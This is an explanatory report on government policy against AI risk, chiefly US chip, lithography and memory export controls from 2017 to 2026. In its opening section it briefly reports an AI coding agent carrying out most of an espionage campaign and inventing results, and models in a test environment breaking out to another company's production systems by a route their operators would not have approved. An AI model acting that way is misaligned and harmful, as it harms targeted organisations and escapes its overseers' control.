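# Government policy tools for AI risk since 2017: chip export controls, testing, reporting duties and safety laws

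## What governments can control, and how the subject reached them

Government policy on AI risk consists of the laws, regulations, executive orders and international agreements meant to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing mass harm. In 2017 a number of governments had AI strategies, but almost none had a binding rule aimed at preventing a disaster. As of autumn 2026, the United States restricts the sale of AI chips abroad, the European Union imposes duties on the developers of the largest models, and California and New York have passed AI safety laws. The American chip controls have the largest financial stakes, but they fit this definition awkwardly because the officials who wrote them were thinking mainly about a rival's military.

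### What counts as a catastrophe

In this field, catastrophic risk means the risk that AI causes mass harm. Someone could misuse a system for weapons or cyberattacks, people could lose control of a system, or AI could help start or widen a war.

Misuse is the best-documented AI risk so far. In September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it attributed to the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, passing off the attacks as defensive security testing. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity* that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the output by hand because the agent invented results. The campaign was not a catastrophe, but the low price of attempting such attacks is worrying.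 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65, and that the best public models now got through more than half of it.

Loss of control means that a system pursues goals its operators did not choose, and they cannot stop it. Sastry and colleagues (2024) warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a future model might spread itself like a computer worm, and that this could begin inside a company before any public release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment the company believed was isolated, had found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski object to the headlines about rogue AI, arguing that the models followed their instructions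 and that the fault lay with the people who lowered the safeguards and built an insecure test environment. They seem right about who was to blame, but the models still reached their target by a route their operators had not considered and would not have approved, which is a small version of what people who worry about control have been describing.

There is more argument than evidence that AI could lead to war. A government might hand military decisions to a system that fails or escalates a conflict, or attack a rival because it fears the rival's lead in AI. Chip controls may leave an adversary's forces weaker, but Sastry and colleagues list worse geopolitical tension among the drawbacks.

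People disagree about how broadly to define dangerous AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it can do catastrophic harm directly, can substantially help to build a system that does, or could be modified to do either. Barnett wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours a halt to frontier development. Under Barnett's definition, a model that only speeds up AI research already qualifies, so a government would have to act well before anyone could identify a weapon. A narrower definition would leave more room for useful products but give governments less time to react.

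### Where a government can act

A government can act on the inputs to AI, on the companies that develop it, on the models, or on other governments.

The main input is compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Governments can control it by limiting sales of chips or of the machines that make them, or by setting conditions on renting chips in a data centre. Rules for developers are more like ordinary regulation, and can require them to report a large training run, publish a safety plan or submit to an audit. Lawmakers usually decide who owes these duties by setting a threshold for training compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26. These rules therefore also depend on measuring compute, but Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*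 that the figures come from the developers themselves, and that neither the United States nor the EU has built an independent technical means of checking them.

Governments act on models by testing them or limiting their release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The United States went much further in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Agreements between states are the least developed policy tool. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines an inspection agency and a chip treaty modelled on those for nuclear technology. Ansari surveyed such proposals in April 2026 and found them at the conceptual or early negotiating stage.

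Sastry and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that punishing harmful use, as governments do with most products, would be enough for AI. First, a copy of a trained model runs on few chips, so officials would struggle to find every copy, and a thief or a hostile state would care little about the penalty. Second, a single use can do damage far beyond its own setting. If a model designs a pathogen for one user, anyone who receives the file has the design too. According to Barnett, training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, while running it takes a single cluster of a few. The model weights, the learned numbers that let their holder run the model, come to about a terabyte for the top openly released systems, which fits on a portable drive. A dangerous model is therefore easiest to find and stop during training.

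### Why chips came first

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute appealing to governments as a policy target. Large installations are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard AI processor of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Chips are excludable, meaning an owner can keep others from using them. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. And very few firms can make them.

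Data, algorithms and talent, the other ingredients of AI, do badly on the same tests. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Talent is hard to measure, and a free country has limited ways to restrict where researchers go and what they think about.

Controlling compute matters only if compute makes a substantial difference to what AI can do. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold rise in thirteen years, and that capability rose with it. They compare compute to uranium, which states control in order to govern nuclear technology.

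The comparison has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Training compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Some data centres are underground or inside other industrial sites, and finding a building does not reveal what runs in it. Algorithmic progress also steadily reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, by a factor of three to sixty a year according to estimates Barnett cites. Even at the lowest rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take roughly 10^24 in four years, well under the thresholds in current law. Uranium enrichment has had no comparable gain in efficiency. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, adds that countries could build their own chip industries, which would remove the present opportunity for control, but it still treats compute as a convenient point of control for now.

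Chips were also a more practical target in 2018, because governments already had the legal powers they needed to restrict them. To audit AI developers, a government would have needed a new law, an agency and some idea of what to audit.

### From design to data centre

Engineers design AI chips with specialised software from a handful of suppliers. Nvidia, the leading designer, owns no leading-edge factory, so it sends its designs to a foundry, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project the pattern onto the wafer with light of very short wavelength. One Dutch company, ASML, makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

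The processor then needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory does this by stacking several memory chips close beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) stresses that packaging, once a low-skill last step, now determines bandwidth, power use and the share of units that work. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron build the units into servers, which go into data centres.

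Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures market concentration at each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. TSMC's 90 per cent share of advanced packaging alone contributes 8,100 (90 × 90).

| Step | Share of the leaders, 2025 | Index |
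|---|---|---|
| Design software | three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| AI chips | one firm, 86% | not available |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan, 92% | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | top firm about 57%; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron hold it all | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud services | three firms, 63% | 1,410 |

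Several of these shares are analysts' estimates and change from quarter to quarter, but no plausible correction would alter the overall pattern. The figure for AI chips needs the most care. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware, estimates that Google held more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, mostly in chips it designed itself. A control that named only Nvidia's products would miss those chips, but one on foundries and memory would still cover them because Google depends on the same few manufacturers.

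Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the compute in Epoch AI's count at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024. The world total passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Most chipmakers do not publish unit sales, so Epoch AI infers many of these numbers from revenue and other indirect evidence. Chips are countable in the sense that an inspector with access could count them, but no government has published such a count.

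Geography matters as much as concentration. ASML is in the Netherlands, the best fabrication and packaging are in Taiwan, and two of the three memory makers are in South Korea. American law therefore covers little of the supply chain unless it applies to foreign factories. Akimitsu observes that antitrust law does not help, because no US merger review can create a second maker of lithography machines.

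Other states also control choke points. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers use. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. The present arrangement may not last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that relies on monitoring chip production, acknowledges that China's domestic supply chain already makes some notable AI chips.

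### How a US export control works

The current legal basis for U.S. export controls is the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in August 2018. The earlier statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept its rules in force under emergency powers. Unlike its predecessors, the new act has no expiry date (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*).

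Congress listed the purposes of export controls in the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019). They include stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preserving American military superiority, preventing serious disruption of critical infrastructure and protecting human rights. The list clearly covers misuse and war, but it covers loss of control barely, if at all. The act governs what leaves the country or reaches a foreign person, and an American company that builds an uncontrollable system at home with American chips is not exporting anything.

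Exporters follow the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces. A company that wants to ship a server full of AI chips abroad first looks for the product on the Commerce Control List, where each item has a classification number. The restricted AI chips and the computers containing them now fall under 3A090 and 4A090. The number and the destination together determine whether the company needs a licence. A product that isn't on the list may still need one, because nearly all goods of American origin fall under the regulations, and BIS can require a licence when the buyer or the intended use is a concern.

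If the company needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which has nine days to take a first step such as granting the application or referring it to other departments. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review it. A department that gives no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. Disagreements go through two committees to a board of cabinet secretaries, within 90 days in all, and then to the President, who has no deadline. A criminal violation of the controls can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

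Officials decide each case under a review policy, which may be a general policy of denial, a presumption of approval or a case-by-case judgement. An administration can allow previously banned trade by changing the review policy, without changing the list. Waivers can have a similar effect. The Congressional Research Service (2021) found that, until shortly before then, BIS had waived licence requirements for many controlled goods bound for civilian users in China, including semiconductors.

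Three further devices do much of the work in the history of AI chips:

- The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. It works by customer, so BIS can cut off one company and leave the rest of a country's trade alone.
- The foreign direct product rule covers goods that never touch American soil. If a foreign factory makes a chip with certain American technology, software or equipment, the chip can fall under US rules as though it came from the United States. Advanced foundries everywhere use some American tools, which gives the rule its reach.
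- An is-informed letter is a private notice from BIS telling one company that it now needs a licence. The 2018 act provides for such individual notice. The letter takes effect at once and without public comment, and competitors may not know that it exists.

The legal definition of an "item" covers commodities, software and technology, and an "export" includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Officials therefore already had a statute they could use when they turned to AI models in June 2026. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the two models off for everybody. But an export still requires something to move or be released. A foreign customer who rents time on chips in a data centre receives no chip, so the definition fits that case badly.

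Congress also warned in the act that controls one country applies alone tend to fail when buyers can get the goods elsewhere. In 2018, few products were harder to get elsewhere than advanced AI chips.

### Rivalry and catastrophe, 2017 to 2022

China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, which aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan has passages on safety and keeping AI controllable, but US officials saw it as a declaration of competition.

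Early warnings of catastrophe came from outside government. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with threats to human survival, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California, where they drew up principles that included planning for catastrophic and existential risks from AI. That July Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and asked them to regulate it early, but no federal rule followed. In February 2018 *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, described the risks of people misusing AI and mostly recommended research and closer work with policymakers.

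In August 2018, Congress put the Export Control Reform Act and a new National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence into the same defence bill. The export act required the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed controls. The law firm Akin Gump (2018) soon advised clients in AI and advanced computing to prepare comments.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which opened at Georgetown University in 2019, belonged partly to both camps. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and its $55 million in initial funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave heavily to work on catastrophic risks from AI. But its publications mostly used the language of national security. One of them mapped the semiconductor supply chain, and Akimitsu still draws on it for lithography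 and fabrication.

The Commission, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, delivered its final report in March 2021. Rivalry with China was a theme throughout. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead in chipmaking and to work with allies to limit lithography exports. They discussed catastrophic risk mainly in connection with war, and asked the United States to commit publicly that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

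The controls of these years had even less to do with AI disasters. BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List in May 2019. Fergusson and colleagues describe the restrictions as part of a wider effort to keep Huawei's equipment out of the world's 5G networks. When BIS added SenseTime, Megvii and other Chinese AI companies to the list that October, it cited the surveillance and repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The Congressional Research Service (2021) says the list was used in this period to restrict trade with Chinese companies tied to the state.

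The restrictions on Huawei became the important precedent. Putting the company on the Entity List had still left it free to buy chips from foreign foundries, so in May and August 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that those foundries made for Huawei with American technology. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Officials had learned that a US rule could stop a Taiwanese manufacturer from supplying a Chinese company, and in October 2022 they used the same approach to restrict the chips that train AI.

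## The October 2022 chip controls and the 2023 revision

The US government first restricted AI chips themselves in a private letter to Nvidia on 26 August 2022. The company now needed a licence to send China or Russia the A100, its main data-centre processor, or the H100, which would soon replace it. Five days later, Nvidia warned investors that the letter could cost it about $400 million in sales that quarter. BIS issued a public rule on 7 October, but had to rewrite it a year later after Nvidia designed new chips to fit under the limits.

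### The reasons officials gave

In a speech on 16 September 2022, the month before the October controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had until then used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He argued that advanced logic and memory chips were so basic to other technologies that the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

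Eighteen months earlier, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had still called for a lead of at least two generations in chipmaking. A government that wants the largest possible lead still gains from delaying its rival after it is two generations ahead. Sullivan also said that sanctions had forced Russia's army to use chips from dishwashers, and concluded that export controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces. He mentioned AI only in passing. When a commenter later quoted the speech, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that Sullivan had been previewing the policy.

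The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mostly military reasons for the October rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes how China used advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions and logistics, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, and improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also raises a human rights concern, the use of AI to monitor and track citizens. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the announced aim was to make it harder for China to buy or produce some of the advanced chips that armed forces use.

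BIS restricted sales to all of China because of the country's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. Officials argued that, under this policy, exporters could no longer tell which goods would end up in a weapons programme. The argument is reasonable for chips, but it could apply to almost any useful technology.

The emphasis on weapons of mass destruction also had a legal use. The 2018 export control act directs the government to control Americans' activities, separately from their exports, when those activities relate to a short list of dangers that includes nuclear devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons and foreign military intelligence. BIS wanted to stop Americans from helping China's advanced chip factories, so it had to connect those factories to that list. The published reasons may therefore not fully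 reflect what worried officials most.

Loss of control is not among those reasons. The 2023 revision refers to "frontier" AI models, but the dangers BIS attached to them were an adversary's weapons, battlefield systems and cyberattacks. One commenter raised a concern about misuse that comes closer to those of AI safety researchers, writing that AI and supercomputers left unmonitored might fall into the wrong hands and threaten the world at large. BIS's entire reply was "BIS agrees."

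Others have since defended chip controls on safety grounds, which BIS did not cite. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying chips to autocracies gives democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. If he is right, the controls reduce the risk of an accident in America by easing the pressure to race China. But this depends on American developers choosing to use the time that way, because the export rules do not require them to slow down. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the controls, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has no competing product, values chip controls as a way to enforce a halt to frontier AI development. That would require controls inside the United States as well, which BIS did not attempt.

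### What the October rule required

BIS issued the rule without asking for public comment and brought it into force in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October. The rule created the classification numbers 3A090, for chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them, and required exporters to get a licence to send either to China. Officials would review most applications under a presumption of denial, and they expected about 1,600 extra applications a year. The rule also restricted machines for making advanced chips, and these restrictions later grew into a large, separate set of controls.

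Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so BIS used foreign direct product rules, as it had against Huawei. It wrote or widened three of these rules, which cover AI chips bound for China, parts for Chinese supercomputers, and goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

The 28 include the National University of Defense Technology, which had built its Tianhe supercomputers with American processors. BIS believed that the machines were used for nuclear weapons work. The 28 also include SenseTime and Megvii, which BIS had listed in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang. BIS's rule on supercomputers defines them as systems that can perform 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet.

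Under the same approach, a Chinese company that had its own AI chips made at a Taiwanese foundry could not import them without a licence if they exceeded the American limits. BIS did not apply the new licence requirement to showing controlled technology to foreign engineers inside the United States.

### The 2022 test and the A800

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, had to be 4,800 or more. Its transfer rate to and from other chips also had to be high enough. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives this threshold as 600 gigabytes per second or more across all inputs and outputs combined, excluding ordinary memory.

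The formula multiplies speed by bit length because a processor can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The product is 4,992 either way (312 × 16 or 624 × 8), so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different precision. The rules included a communication limit because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. These chips must constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves them idle.

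The A100's link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS had in effect based both limits on Nvidia's existing product, so Nvidia needed to change only one number to fall outside the controls. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with the same processing power and the link cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the computer adds about 64, for a total of 464. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's test and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. In 2023 it followed with the H800, an H100 with its link cut to the same speed.

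The slower link between chips inconvenienced Chinese developers, but they could arrange their training runs to send less data over it. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had placed orders with Nvidia worth $5 billion, mostly for A800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged the weakness in its test in the 2023 rule, writing that it had learned of chips below the limits with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

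Companies complained that the 2022 rule took effect almost at once. BIS officials answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. Even so, those buyers had about a year to buy the A800 and H800 before the 2023 revision restricted them.

### The 2023 test

BIS released its revision on 17 October 2023, with a general effective date of 17 November. On 23 October it told Nvidia that the licence requirement for Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately.

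In the revision, BIS replaced the transfer rate with two measures of the chip itself. BIS said in one reply to commenters that it was keeping the transfer rate, but the new entry contains no such test, and the law firm Baker McKenzie and the National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) both list it as removed.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a tidier version of the old calculation. Commenters had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning in the industry, so BIS specified what to count. AI processors spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, and each such step counts as two operations:

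TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions) × bit length

The A100 performs 156 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, as before. A manufacturer must use the bit length that gives the highest result, but may ignore the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of smaller chips. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four, each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, and a customer could buy four times as many. But each quarter would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would match the original's and it would still need a licence. Only area made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding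 cheap silicon with older transistors.

The cut-offs form two tiers:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | licence, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | advance notice, possibly a licence |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | advance notice, possibly a licence |

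The table describes data-centre chips. A chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres falls outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800. If its TPP is 4,800 or more, the exporter may use the notice procedure. Baker McKenzie gives certain high-end gaming chips as an example of chips the exclusion covers. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, slightly too high for the exclusion. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the RTX 4090 D, which has roughly a tenth fewer processing cores.

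The two rules give very different results for Nvidia's data-centre chips. The next table uses Nvidia's peak rates for operations on 8-bit numbers, without zero-skipping, for the fastest version of each chip. The area listed for the H20 is based on the assumption that it uses the same piece of silicon as the H100.

| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Link (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
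|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 8 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 600 | licence | licence |
| A800 | 624 | 8 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 400 | free | licence |
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | licence | licence |
| H800 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | free | licence |
| H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | 900 | free | free |

"Free" here means that the chip's performance did not trigger a licence requirement. A sale to a company on the Entity List or to a military user could still need a licence.

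Nvidia designed the H20 to fit within the 2023 rule's limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is about 1 per cent below the 2,400 at which the notice requirement begins. The requirement also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, but the H20's density is only 2.91. Nvidia could therefore sell it without notifying BIS under the new procedure.

The H20 reversed the A800's compromise. It had the full 900-gigabyte-per-second link, which BIS no longer restricted, but about 85 per cent less processing power than the H100. This was a much bigger sacrifice than the A800's, so the 2023 test did make the legal chip worse for training. The test did less to limit running finished models, because neither TPP nor density measures memory, and a chip generating text often spends more time fetching numbers from memory than calculating. The H20's memory is faster than the original H100's.

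### Notice instead of a licence

BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing for the chips between the tiers. An exporter with a written purchase order from a Chinese customer files a notice, which BIS and the other export control departments have 25 calendar days to review. If they do not object, the exporter receives a confirmation number and may ship; otherwise, it must apply for a licence. One notice covers all shipments under the same purchase order, and nobody may use the exception to supply a military user.

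A client note on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' analyses, describes this as a "grey zone" of chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might restrict later. The arrangement lets officials see who is buying and stop a sale without writing a new rule, but it covers only chips above the lower cut-offs. Sellers also found ambiguities, and BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) confirmed that a computer containing one of these chips needs a notice just as the chip does.

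### Other countries and Chinese companies abroad

The 2022 rule at first applied only to China, and BIS later added Macau. BIS then found credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China, so it widened the rule in two ways.

The licence requirement now also applies to countries on three lists that BIS keeps for national security, missile technology and arms embargoes, except for those it treats as close partners. These countries, 43 by Mondaq's count, include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Officials presume denial for countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and presume approval for most others. The wider rule therefore did little at first to stop ordinary sales to the Gulf, but it gave the US government a record of them and a chance to refuse them.

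BIS also requires a licence to send the restricted chips anywhere in the world if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an arms embargo. For example, an exporter needs a licence to ship the chips to a data centre in Germany run by a Chinese company's subsidiary, but not to one run by a German-owned company.

Neither change stops a Chinese company from renting time on chips that someone else owns. A commenter had pointed this out after the 2022 rule, and BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. It asked cloud companies for their views, including on whether they should have to check who their customers are.

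### Limits on American citizens and residents

Since 12 October 2022, "US persons", including citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, have needed a licence for certain work that helps factories in China make advanced chips. The work includes shipping and servicing equipment, even when the equipment contains nothing American and is otherwise outside US export law. Earlier rules of this kind mostly applied when people knew they were contributing to a weapons programme. The new rule applies even if they cannot find out what the chips are for.

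Commenters called the limits on US persons' work in China an unprecedented shift of the burden onto individuals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) disagreed, pointing to a rule on rockets and drones that had worked similarly for about 19 years. In 2023 it narrowed the limits. Administrative and clerical work no longer counts, published information and basic research are exempt, and a foreign employer is not responsible if it does not know that an employee is a US person. Another commenter predicted that some engineers would give up their citizenship to keep working in China. BIS replied that it "highly discourages" this and warned that they might not be able to come back.

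The limits on Americans' work apply to chipmaking. One commenter noticed that BIS had written no equivalent for supercomputing. This gap suggests that dangerous AI systems were not the agency's main concern, since a regulator worried mainly about them would care at least as much about Americans who help build them as about those who service factory equipment.

### Objections and replies

Nvidia objected mainly that the controls would create its future competitors. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times in May 2023 that Chinese companies would build their own chips if they could not buy them from the United States, and that American industry risked enormous damage. The next month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, warned of a permanent loss of opportunity in one of the world's largest markets.

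BIS heard similar arguments in some of the 43 comments on the 2022 rule. It conceded that the controls might give Chinese suppliers an opening, but said it had chosen "key gateway items" that China could not yet make and would adjust the controls as this changed. In the same document it asked the public what China could make, so officials were evidently unsure.

Another commenter challenged the military justification, writing that most Chinese weapons use older chips that China makes at home, so the controls would have little effect on them. BIS accepted that this was true of certain weapons but said that the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers used to design them, depend on advanced chips. That is plausible for design work. But because BIS gave up on telling military and civilian users apart, the rule blocks a very large civilian market to reach a small number of military users.

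The Chinese government accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance, and in December 2022 it filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle questions of national security. BIS also insisted that it had not written the controls to protect American industry. In an April 2023 speech, Sullivan called the controls narrowly tailored and denied that they were a technology blockade, as China had described them. His earlier call for the largest possible lead made this harder to believe, because it gave China little reason to expect the restrictions to stay narrow.

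Some commenters worried about the effect on relations between the United States and China. One warned that China might retaliate with trade restrictions, and China introduced controls on gallium in 2023. Another urged more cooperation to lower the risk of a military conflict. BIS answered that the U.S. government was working with China in other areas to reduce tension. It did not discuss whether the chip controls might make war more likely, which is the only objection in the record that directly concerns a catastrophe.

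In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a defence conference in California that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a cut-off so that China could still use it for AI, she would control the new chip the next day. Nvidia's redesigned H20 chip was already on its way to market by then, but the US government did not require an export licence for it until April 2025.

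## Controls on chipmaking machines and memory

A ban on selling finished chips works only while the buyer cannot make its own. China has companies that can design AI processors and factories that can make them, though not as well as TSMC. A factory that already owns the right machines can keep producing chips for years, even if other countries restrict exports. The United States therefore restricts chipmaking machines as well as chips, and in December 2024 it added the memory that AI processors need. The controls on machines and memory depend heavily on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

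### Lithography and the first equipment rules

In 2018 a Chinese customer, reportedly the foundry SMIC, ordered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine from ASML. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the Dutch government let the export licence lapse in 2019, three years before the United States introduced its chip rules. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

Chinese factories could still buy the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, and sharpen the image by shining it through a film of water. When a pattern is too fine for one exposure, the factory prints it in several passes, each of which must line up almost perfectly with the last. This takes longer and ruins more chips, so refusing EUV machines made advanced Chinese chips more expensive but did not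 prevent their production. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips on immersion DUV machines from ASML and Nikon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

The American rule of October 2022 went after the factories. It required a licence for certain listed machines, and for almost anything under US jurisdiction that was going to a Chinese plant making advanced chips. A plant counted as advanced if it made any of three products:

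- logic chips of the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or better, or with three-dimensional transistors
- working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch, a measure of how tightly the circuits sit, of 18 nanometres or less
- flash memory with 128 or more layers

This and the limits on work by US persons forced American toolmakers to stop supplying and servicing those plants. Their Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep doing both, the weakness Congress had warned of in the 2018 export control act.

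In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished agreement. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's more capable immersion machines. Neither country named China as the target. In October 2023 the United States widened its own equipment list and extended its controls to some older ASML models. The Dutch government took over licensing for those models a year later.

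These long gaps between announcement and enforcement gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 46 per cent in the third quarter of 2023. The delays arose partly because officials needed time to get their allies to join.

### Why memory limits an AI chip

A chip generating text often has to wait for data from its memory. A language model with 35 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the chip must read all of those weights from memory. Nvidia's H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so for a single user it can produce at most 48 tokens per second (3,350 ÷ 70). Its arithmetic units are fast enough for about 14,000. Operators narrow the gap by serving many users at once, because the chip can then read the weights once for all of them, but memory speed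 still limits much of the work.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked chips connected to the processor by thousands of very short wires. One HBM3 stack delivers about 819 gigabytes per second, compared with around 45 for an ordinary server memory module. If a Chinese designer had a good processor but only ordinary memory, the processor would be idle most of the time because data would arrive too slowly.

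The rule of 2 December 2024 defines the controlled memory by its bandwidth density:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

Memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre needs a licence for export to China. An HBM3 stack covers roughly 120 square millimetres, which gives it a density of nearly 7, and even the older HBM2 has a density of almost 3. The threshold therefore covered all the HBM then in production. BIS left a narrow exception for memory with a density below 3.3 that is being shipped to a packaging plant.

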